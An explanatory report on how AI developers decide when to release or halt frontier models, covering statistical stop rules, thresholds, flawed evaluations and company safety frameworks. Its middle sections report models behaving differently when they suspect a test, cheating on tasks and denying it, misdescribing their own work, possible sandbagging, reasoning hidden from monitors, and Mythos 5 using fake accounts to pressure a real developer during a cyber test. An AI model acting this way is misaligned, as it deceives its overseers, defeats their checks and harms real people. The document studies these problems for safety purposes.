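Once people are using a model, its developer can count actual harms. In another invented example, a company will move from a preview to general release only if it can show with 95% confidence that serious harm occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations. The preview produces 10,000 conversations and no serious harm.

Suppose a company sets a limit of one harmful conversation in 10,000 and sees no harm in 10,000 test conversations. This result doesn't show that the model meets the limit. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no harm in the test would be 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To bring that chance down to 5%, the company needs to test about 30,000 conversations.

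Medical researchers do this calculation with a shortcut called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. For 10,000 conversations, that is three in 10,000, or three times the company's limit. The true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make a side effect that never appeared in trials look more common than it is. Similarly, a perfectly safe model would fail this test after a short preview.

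The company can still pass if some harms occur, but it needs more conversations.

| Serious harms observed | Conversations needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 47,000 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | about 78,000 |
| 4 | about 92,000 |
| 5 | about 105,000 |

Up to four harms in 100,000 conversations would therefore pass, but five would not. The company should choose the number of conversations before the preview starts. If it extends the preview every time the result falls short, an unsafe model gets extra chances to pass.

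Showing that a model is too dangerous takes much less data than showing that it is safe enough to release. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, four or more harms would occur in 10,000 conversations only about 2% of the time, so four harms are good evidence that the rate is too high. With fewer than four, the company can't tell whether the rate is above or below the limit. It could reasonably stop the preview if four harms occur in the first 10,000 conversations, and still wait for at least 30,000 conversations before general release.

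All of this assumes that harms are independent and that the company detects every one, and neither assumption is likely to be quite true. If one person finds a way around the safeguards and posts it online, a hundred people may use it the same evening. A long period without detected harms before the post is then little evidence about the risk afterwards.

Missed harms are at least as serious a problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before trusting a report of none. If the company's monitoring catches only half of serious harms, the company needs about 60,000 conversations with no detected harm instead of 30,000. Three detected harms in 100,000 conversations would no longer pass, because the upper limit on the true rate would be about 1.6 in 10,000. The monitoring may also miss harms outside the conversation, such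 as a fraud the victim notices two months later.

### Checking more than once

A company will probably check the results every day rather than wait for 30,000 conversations, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a safe model has a 5% chance of setting off the stop rule at each check. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Running 20 different tests on the same day has the same effect.

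The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of checks. Each of the 20 checks then gets a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, which keeps the total at or below 5% even when the checks are related, as they usually are because each daily check includes the previous days' conversations. But every check becomes less sensitive, and a company that checks every hour would need extremely strong evidence at any one check to stop the model.

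Sequential tests handle this better because they are designed for data that is checked continuously. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a sequential alarm for AI systems in use. The alarm keeps a running score that compares how well the data fit the permitted rate of harm with how well they fit a higher rate.

A simplified version for the rollout example compares the permitted rate of one serious harm in 10,000 conversations with a rate of five in 10,000. The score starts at 1. Each conversation with a serious harm multiplies it by 5, because harm is five times as likely under the higher rate. Each conversation without one multiplies it by about 0.9996. The company stops the model if the score reaches 20. That happens if there are two harms in the first 560 or so conversations, three in the first 4,600, or four in the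 first 8,600. For a model that meets the limit, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the company checks the score. The full method averages the scores for many possible higher rates, so the company doesn't have to guess one.

The 5% limit on false alarms holds even if conversations aren't independent, as long as the chance of harm in the next conversation never exceeds the permitted rate, whatever happened in earlier ones. It doesn't guarantee that the company will catch a dangerous model quickly.

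Software companies already use sequential tests in staged releases. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) explains canary tests, in which a company randomly gives some users the new version of a program and others the current one, and blocks the new version if it performs significantly worse. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes Netflix's system for these tests, which monitors the results continuously and can stop a test automatically. A difference in playback errors shows up quickly because the errors are common. Serious harms from an AI model should be much rarer, so a similar test would take longer to detect them.

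User behaviour also changes at each stage of a release, which can set off an alarm even if the model is no more dangerous than before. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points to methods that react only to changes that worsen a system's performance, so that harmless changes don't lead to a costly intervention.

A company that wants fewer false alarms has to accept missing more real problems. *CURA* (2026) measured this trade-off for an alarm that monitors AI agents as they operate a computer and is meant to detect runs that will fail. The alarm caught 24% of failures when the permitted false-alarm rate was 5%, 41% when it was 10%, and 56% when it was 20%.

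The right balance between false positives, which stop a safe model, and false negatives, which let a dangerous one through, depends on how much harm each does. Koessler and colleagues also discuss this choice. If letting a dangerous model through would be 99 times as bad as a needless pause, the company should pause when it thinks the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, it should pause only when that chance is above 50%. False alarms can also do more harm as they accumulate, because staff who have seen ten may take the eleventh less seriously.

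### Fixed numbers or expert judgment

The best argument for a fixed number is that it stops a company from deciding what a score means only after seeing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. That freedom is most dangerous when a release is a week away and customers are waiting. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues were worried about this. Of 98 statements, they agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and next most strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54).

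Numbers also let outsiders check whether a company kept its promise. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which commits them to very little. Precise predictions are also easier to learn from. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If the yearly figures show no increase, everyone can see that the model was wrong. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove.

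Supporters of expert judgment reply that a score leaves out everything the test wasn't designed to measure. Suppose two models each solve 18 of the 40 tasks. One fails the remaining 22 because it can't work out how to begin, while the other fails them because a software tool keeps crashing one step before the end. An expert who reads the records would immediately see that the second model is much more worrying, but a rule based on the score would treat the two the same.

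A numerical threshold can also become a target. A developer that knows the threshold is 50% might keep adjusting a model until it scores 49%, without making it much safer. The experts in the survey agreed that thresholds are open to this problem (1.20). An exact number can also make a rule look more scientific than it is. The 50% threshold in the hospital example rests partly on what a few advisers thought. Microsoft's policy, which METR quotes, uses qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while understanding of frontier AI risks is still developing. Of the twelve policies, only xAI's and Magic's rely heavily on numerical test scores.

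The survey doesn't settle the argument. The experts gave mild support to numerical thresholds (an average of 0.62), although about a third neither agreed nor disagreed. Their average was 0.00 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block deployment, mainly because they didn't trust current methods of estimating risk. This distrust is a reason to doubt strict rules based on risk estimates, but a weaker reason to doubt rules based on a test score, which people can at least measure.

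Medicine combines the two approaches. *Safety and Tolerability of Lactobacillus reuteri DSM 17938* describes a trial in which 30 healthy adults were to take a probiotic for 56 days. The researchers calculated in advance how many cases of each possible side effect would suggest more than twice the risk in the general population. The cut-offs included 29 cases of fever, 24 of diarrhoea and three of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Reaching a cut-off would halt the trial, and an expert safety board would then review the evidence.

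AI developers could have an evaluation score above a set threshold automatically trigger actions that are easy to reverse, such as delaying a release or keeping a preview at its current size. The pause would then take effect without a debate that prolongs the risk, and experts could use it to find out whether the model is dangerous or the evaluation is faulty. Shutting down a service that hospitals depend on is harder to undo and can itself cause harm, so there is a better case for having people confirm that decision, provided they have a deadline. Experts should also be free to stop a model that scores below the threshold, but they should have to put their reasons in writing before continuing with one that scores above it.

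## When the evaluation gives the wrong answer

A carefully written stop rule can still let a dangerous model through if the test result behind it is wrong. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, published figures that cast doubt on the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. During AISI's alignment testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

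### Models that recognise a test

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does in it. A model that suspects a test nearly everywhere, including in ordinary use, can't save its good behaviour for tests, but one that suspects a test only when there is one could behave well for AISI and differently for customers.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states went through transcripts of automated tests, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35%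 for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. But cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changes, or even in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as low for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

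Without an estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, a company can only work out the worst case. Suppose 1,000 test conversations contain no serious misbehaviour. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the true rate is about 0.3%, but a company that relies on this figure is assuming that awareness has no effect. In the worst case, awareness prevents all misbehaviour, so only the conversations in which the model is unaware of the test count. If the model is aware in 43% of the conversations, 570 remain and the limit rises to about 0.5%. If it is aware in 96%, 40 remain and the limit is about 7%. The real effect is probably smaller, since a passing thought about being in a test may not change the model's behaviour.

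Two experiments published in November 2026 suggest that a model's beliefs about the purpose of a test strongly affect how it behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one sentence telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative. The experiment took a couple of days, and it used the kind of change that had been most revealing in earlier work, so the typical effect may be smaller.

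*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The models worked as agents on long tasks and had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective and telling it a wrong one moved its performance substantially in opposite directions. peralice's added sentence also hinted at the objective, which may be why it had such a large effect.

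Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model may also behave badly because it thinks no real people are involved. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

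A misunderstanding doesn't seem to fully explain this behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often concluded that its targets weren't real, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that it is in a simulation. A stop rule could follow this advice by counting bad behaviour in full while giving good behaviour less weight if the model suspected a test.

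XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The improvement should carry over to real use if it comes from better training, but it may not if the models have only become better at noticing tests.

One way to settle such disputes is to suppress the parts of a model's internal activity that represent being in a test and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and again in the system card for Mythos Preview. This method doesn't require a test realistic enough to fool the model, but it could also disturb other behaviour.

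Comparing tests with real use is less precise, because real situations never match test questions exactly, but it measures what a release decision depends on. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison shows that this method can reveal an error that test scores alone would not, and OpenAI has started to track the gap between the two. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also describes simulating deployment, monitoring models during training and internal use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour. Monitoring internal use is especially useful for a staged release because it can find a problem before any outsider has the model.

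### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test of its abilities could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would defeat a capability threshold, because the model's score would look the same as a weaker model's. For example, a model that could solve 30 of 40 hacking tasks might solve only ten.

There is much less evidence about sandbagging than about evaluation awareness, partly because a test of whether a model *can* underperform, such as the one Anthropic ran on Sonnet 4.5 with research tasks, doesn't show whether it would do so during a real evaluation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses deliberate underperformance together with evaluation awareness in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic argued in its August report that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities,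 but listed as a limitation that they may be stronger than it believes.

A low score alone isn't good evidence of sandbagging. The six OpenAI models did worse in tests than in real use, but the gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test, so confusion seems a more likely explanation than deliberate underperformance.

Testers can check for sandbagging by comparing a model's scores with its everyday work. If a model fails research exercises while the company's own researchers rely on it for similar tasks, either the exercises are flawed or the model is deliberately underperforming. METR (2026) had both kinds of information when it assessed Mythos 5.1. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and METR ran a few tests of its own. The comparison works only if the company answers accurately,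 and it is least useful for crimes that no employee would ask the model to commit.

Testers can also read the reasoning a model writes down, but models can do more and more without writing it down, so a transcript with no sign of sandbagging is becoming weaker evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, some maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models it had tested earlier was about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where bad behaviour would be hard to hide or would need long reasoning.

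### Weak elicitation

Testers can also underestimate a model that performs as well as the test setup allows. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do, for example by giving it better tools, clearer instructions, more attempts or more computing time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated attacks, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. If its true chance of success was 30% per attempt, a tester who made one attempt would have had a 70% chance of missing the ability. Ten attempts would have reduced that to about 3%.

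A limit on how much text a model can process during a test may be high enough for an old model but too low for a new one. For another of AISI's simulated attacks, Epoch AI counted only runs in which models could process up to 100 million tokens, or fragments of text. It made an exception for OpenAI's older GPT-4o because it had stopped improving long before it reached its limit of 10 million.

Poor tools can hide ability too. Anthropic asked teams of experts to work on difficult biology problems with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools rather than to the model's ability. A determined group could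 fix such problems, so the exercise may underestimate how much the model could help that group. Mowshowitz, who quotes these results, agrees that the model hadn't reached Anthropic's next biology threshold but wants the company to explain what score would have met it.

Outside testers may find abilities that the developer missed, but they need realistic conditions, which can be dangerous. AISI had allowed internet access in its cyber tests because real attackers have it. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the Mythos 5 incident, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing resumed around October 1. By then AISI had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reassessed their design. These changes make an accident less likely, but limiting a model's access may also hide some of its abilities.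 Because outside tests can be paused, developers have reason to decide in advance what happens if one isn't available.

A wider margin helps when the developer can roughly estimate the error. If better tools have usually added ten percentage points to a score, the developer can set its early-warning line ten points lower. It can also strengthen safeguards beyond what the test result seems to require. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, though this doesn't show how much the wider margin contributed. The company was still trying to reduce the number of harmless requests its filters wrongly flagged.

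### Tests that have become too easy

A margin cannot fix a test that nearly every new model passes. Such a test is saturated, meaning scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously tested, and METR could not set an upper limit. It concluded from other evidence that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

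Saturation also makes it unclear what a score above a threshold means. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training could run a simulated influence campaign. The model scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and because the targets were simulated rather than human. These are fair reasons to doubt that the model had reached the threshold, but they don't show that it hadn't. Under a rule that counts an inconclusive test as failed, the company would have had to treat the model as over the threshold until it ran a better test.

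Harder tests help. Several of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, so the two models looked more alike than they were. Epoch AI reports that two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, revealed large differences in ability. CyScenarioBench is also still far from saturated. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. Developers have to keep writing such tests, and it is better to start before the old ones are saturated. A stop rule could require a replacement once any model scores above, say, 80%.

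### Flawed tests, leaked answers and cheating

A benchmark's highest achievable score can be below 100%. ExploitGym tests whether models can turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks, but its creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the kind of attack the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treats 65%, or about 584 flaws, as a perfect score. If a company set its stop line at 50% without knowing that some tasks were impossible, it would release a model that exploited 400 flaws. That model's raw score would be 45%, but it would have solved about 69% of the tasks Epoch AI considers possible.

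Other faults push scores up. If the answers to a test have leaked into a model's training data, the model may remember a solution that it couldn't have worked out. Cybench, for example, takes its tasks from hacking competitions that were recent in 2024, so models trained later may have seen published solutions. Cheating also raises scores. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI checked five frontier models on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated. Most of the models didn't admit it when asked, so asking them is a poor check.

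An inflated score can stop the release of a model that lacks the dangerous ability. But if the model inflated its score by cheating, the company shouldn't simply discard the result, because the model may also cheat on real tasks.

Developers can keep test items private, replace old ones and have people read the transcripts, though skimming can mislead them. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating by Fable 5.2, the grader appeared to be wrong. A closer reading showed that the grader was right and that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

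### Testing one model and releasing another

An evaluation may be accurate but describe a different version of the model from the one released. Developers often give outsiders an early version so that testing can begin before training ends. Some evaluations of Mythos Preview used an early version that was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. The results changed when AISI and others tested the April version, which is good evidence for repeating important tests on the final model. METR (2026) likewise tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations September 23, nearly seven weeks before the release.

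The tested model and the released product can also have different safeguards. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, and the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. That result is useful for judging the model itself, but the released product should do better. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. A test of what the underlying model can do applies to both, but a test of Fable's filters is no evidence that Mythos is safe to release widely.

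The test environment may not be what the testers think it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cyber tests built by an outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

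Anthropic's search for these incidents also shows how much monitoring depends on which transcripts are searched. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it left out a set of tests that also had internet access, where the company later found the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out, and found no other case as serious.

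Developers can repeat tests after release and monitor real use to catch unexpected differences from pre-release testing. In 2025, for example, OpenAI rolled back an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. Both measures can shorten the time that developers rely on a wrong result, but neither prevents the first harm.

### Was the restriction on Mythos Preview justified?

Errors in the other direction lead a company to hold back a model it could safely release. Some critics thought Anthropic had done this with Mythos Preview. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe.

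Epoch AI's review in June distinguished between two abilities that Anthropic had claimed for Mythos Preview, finding flaws in software and exploiting known flaws. To measure exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considered Mythos Preview much better at exploiting flaws.

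The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic was giving Project Glasswing's members usage credits, so people may have found more flaws because they spent more on looking. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used as examples. In curl, a widely used program, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl is an unusually hard case, though, because people had already checked it with several AI tools.

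A fairer test would run Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget. If the older model found nearly as many flaws, Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview's ability to find them would look exaggerated.

The restriction could still be justified. An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, so if earlier models could already find flaws, a model that is much better at exploiting them gives attackers the part they lacked. Epoch AI concluded that if the model were generally available, defenders would probably have to repair software much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence against this, because GPT-5.5 was worse at exploiting flaws.

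The strongest reason for doubt is that most tests don't measure attacks on well-defended organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, but the journalist Tom Quinn reports that AISI couldn't determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. Anthropic had enough evidence to restrict the release temporarily, but not enough to know how much damage an unrestricted release would have done.

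It is hard to tell afterwards whether a restriction was a false alarm. If no wave of attacks follows, the restriction may have worked or been unnecessary. A developer can learn more by scheduling new tests when it imposes the restriction.

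## What company policies and published guidance promise

A developer with an ambiguous test result relies on the policy it wrote beforehand. Many of these policies stem from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen organisations signed voluntary commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai.

### The Seoul commitments

Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promises to set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless mitigated. It also promises to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and monitor how close its models are to them. It may develop or deploy a model further only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguard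 can keep the risk below them, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This promise covers development as well as release, so a company would break it by continuing to train a dangerous model, even if it kept the model from the public. The promise also applies regardless of what competitors do. Some later policies are weaker on both points.

The main weakness of the commitments is that each company decides for itself what is intolerable. A signatory could set its threshold so high that no model will reach it for years. The commitments require that people can assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which should rule out the vaguest wording, but they don't specify who makes that assessment. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly.

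The companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In December 2025, METR listed twelve companies with published policies, ten of which were original signatories. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai were missing from the list.

### Four frameworks compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version, from April 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2. Meta's framework dates from April 2026. For Google DeepMind, the table uses version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, except for the competitor clause, which comes from the previous version.

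| Company | Trigger | Promised action | What the promise covers | What lets work continue | Competitors' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | High: no release without safeguards. Critical: halt development | Release, training, and some internal use | Safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | OpenAI may require weaker safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
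| Anthropic | Four thresholds, for two kinds of weapons work, sabotage by AI, and automated research | Publish a case that the benefits justify the risk; delay if clearly in the lead | Development and deployment, but the promise to delay applies only in the lead | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the loss of the lead | The promise to delay depends on it |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Hold back deployment or development if safeguards fall short | Release, development, and some internal use | A safety case that the company's reviewers accept | Some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt them |
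| Meta | "High" or "Critical" risk of contributing to a catastrophe | Proceed only with safeguards | Release, development and internal use | Tests showing that safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" | No explicit exception |

### OpenAI's promise to halt development

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing route to such harm, and Critical capability if it creates a new one. In cybersecurity, for example, a model has High capability if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It has Critical capability if, given tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

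A High rating mainly restricts release, but it also requires OpenAI to protect the model against theft during development. If the rating is for cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before staff use it on a large scale.

If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had no such standard when it published the framework, and said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level. OpenAI therefore decides what will end its own halt, and may do so when it already knows what each week of delay costs. Specifying the standard shouldn't be enough, because OpenAI also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but it gives no measure of what is sufficient.

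The framework doesn't specify which score makes a model Critical. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but they aren't in the framework, and crossing one doesn't by itself decide the classification. An internal advisory group also considers other evidence, such as how reliable the test was. This protects against the flawed tests described in the previous section, but it also lets people argue about the result once they have seen it.

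One of OpenAI's Critical thresholds, the one for self-improvement, includes a number. A model meets it by causing a generation's worth of progress (such as from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), and sustaining that pace for several months. At four weeks per generation, three months of evidence would mean about three new generations of models before the halt began. OpenAI calls this measure a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which has no number.

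The first version of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), rated a model's risk from low to critical with safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. The second version still provides for a halt but judges the model's capabilities and safeguards separately, because OpenAI came to think that repeating capability tests on a safeguarded model was flawed. This is probably an improvement, since a model that refuses a tester's question may still answer an attacker's. OpenAI also shifted priority from safety drills to continuous attempts to break its safeguards, although those attempts don't give staff practice in stopping a model.

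A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high, and worries that a model could massively help human attackers before it "automates" anything. The critic also finds it very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need that its safeguards work. But the critic considers misuse of a hosted model relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and OpenAI can then withdraw the model. The framework does not promise that OpenAI would withdraw it.

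On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company would change the framework to cover training and deployment together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave its model Astra the first Critical rating, as the company announced in *Path to Astra*.

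### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, sorting models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own protections. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central promise, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their development outpaced the company's safety procedures. This unusually clear commitment covered training and applied regardless of what other companies did.

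Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from February 24, 2026, removed the pause commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, confirms the removal but stresses that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. The policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic uses the industry-wide recommendations to guide its planning, but says it can't commit to following them on its own.

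The lists are organised around four thresholds:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons.
- It can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones.
- It has enough access and ability inside an important organisation that it could plausibly carry out sabotage, making a later catastrophe much more likely.
- It can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

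Anthropic defines the last of these most precisely, and for now applies it only to AI research. It considers the threshold met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if the effective computing power behind a model normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

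Meeting the AI research threshold doesn't automatically stop development or deployment. Anthropic plans, among other things, to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble. It promises a delay only if it has, or is about to have, a model over the threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations.

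Evidence about competitors' unreleased models is hard to get, so the condition could go unmet even when Anthropic is ahead. The delay might also be short. Mythos Preview, for instance, was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws.

Anthropic now relies heavily on disclosure in place of its old promise. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must say whether it believes it has crossed the thresholds and why the benefits justify the risks. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model partly because other companies' models are just as dangerous, it must explain that comparison, and its board must approve the report. These reports give outsiders much more to challenge than a score and a verdict would, but they don't prevent a company from taking a serious risk that it has honestly disclosed.

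#### The argument over the change

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that society cares about the total risk from all AI models, not one company's share. If a careful company pauses and others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses the position that lets it do safety research and influence policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an unnamed executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

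The argument depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. Pausing slows everyone a little if a careful company's newest model mostly spurs its rivals on, but it achieves less if they would carry on exactly as before. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It could have prepared by keeping its commitment to pause and adding an exception for that situation.

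Critics also point out that other people had relied on the promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's side concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself to pause under some conditions, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In reply, a critic reports having heard from employees more than a dozen times that the policy was exactly such a commitment. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some conclude that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

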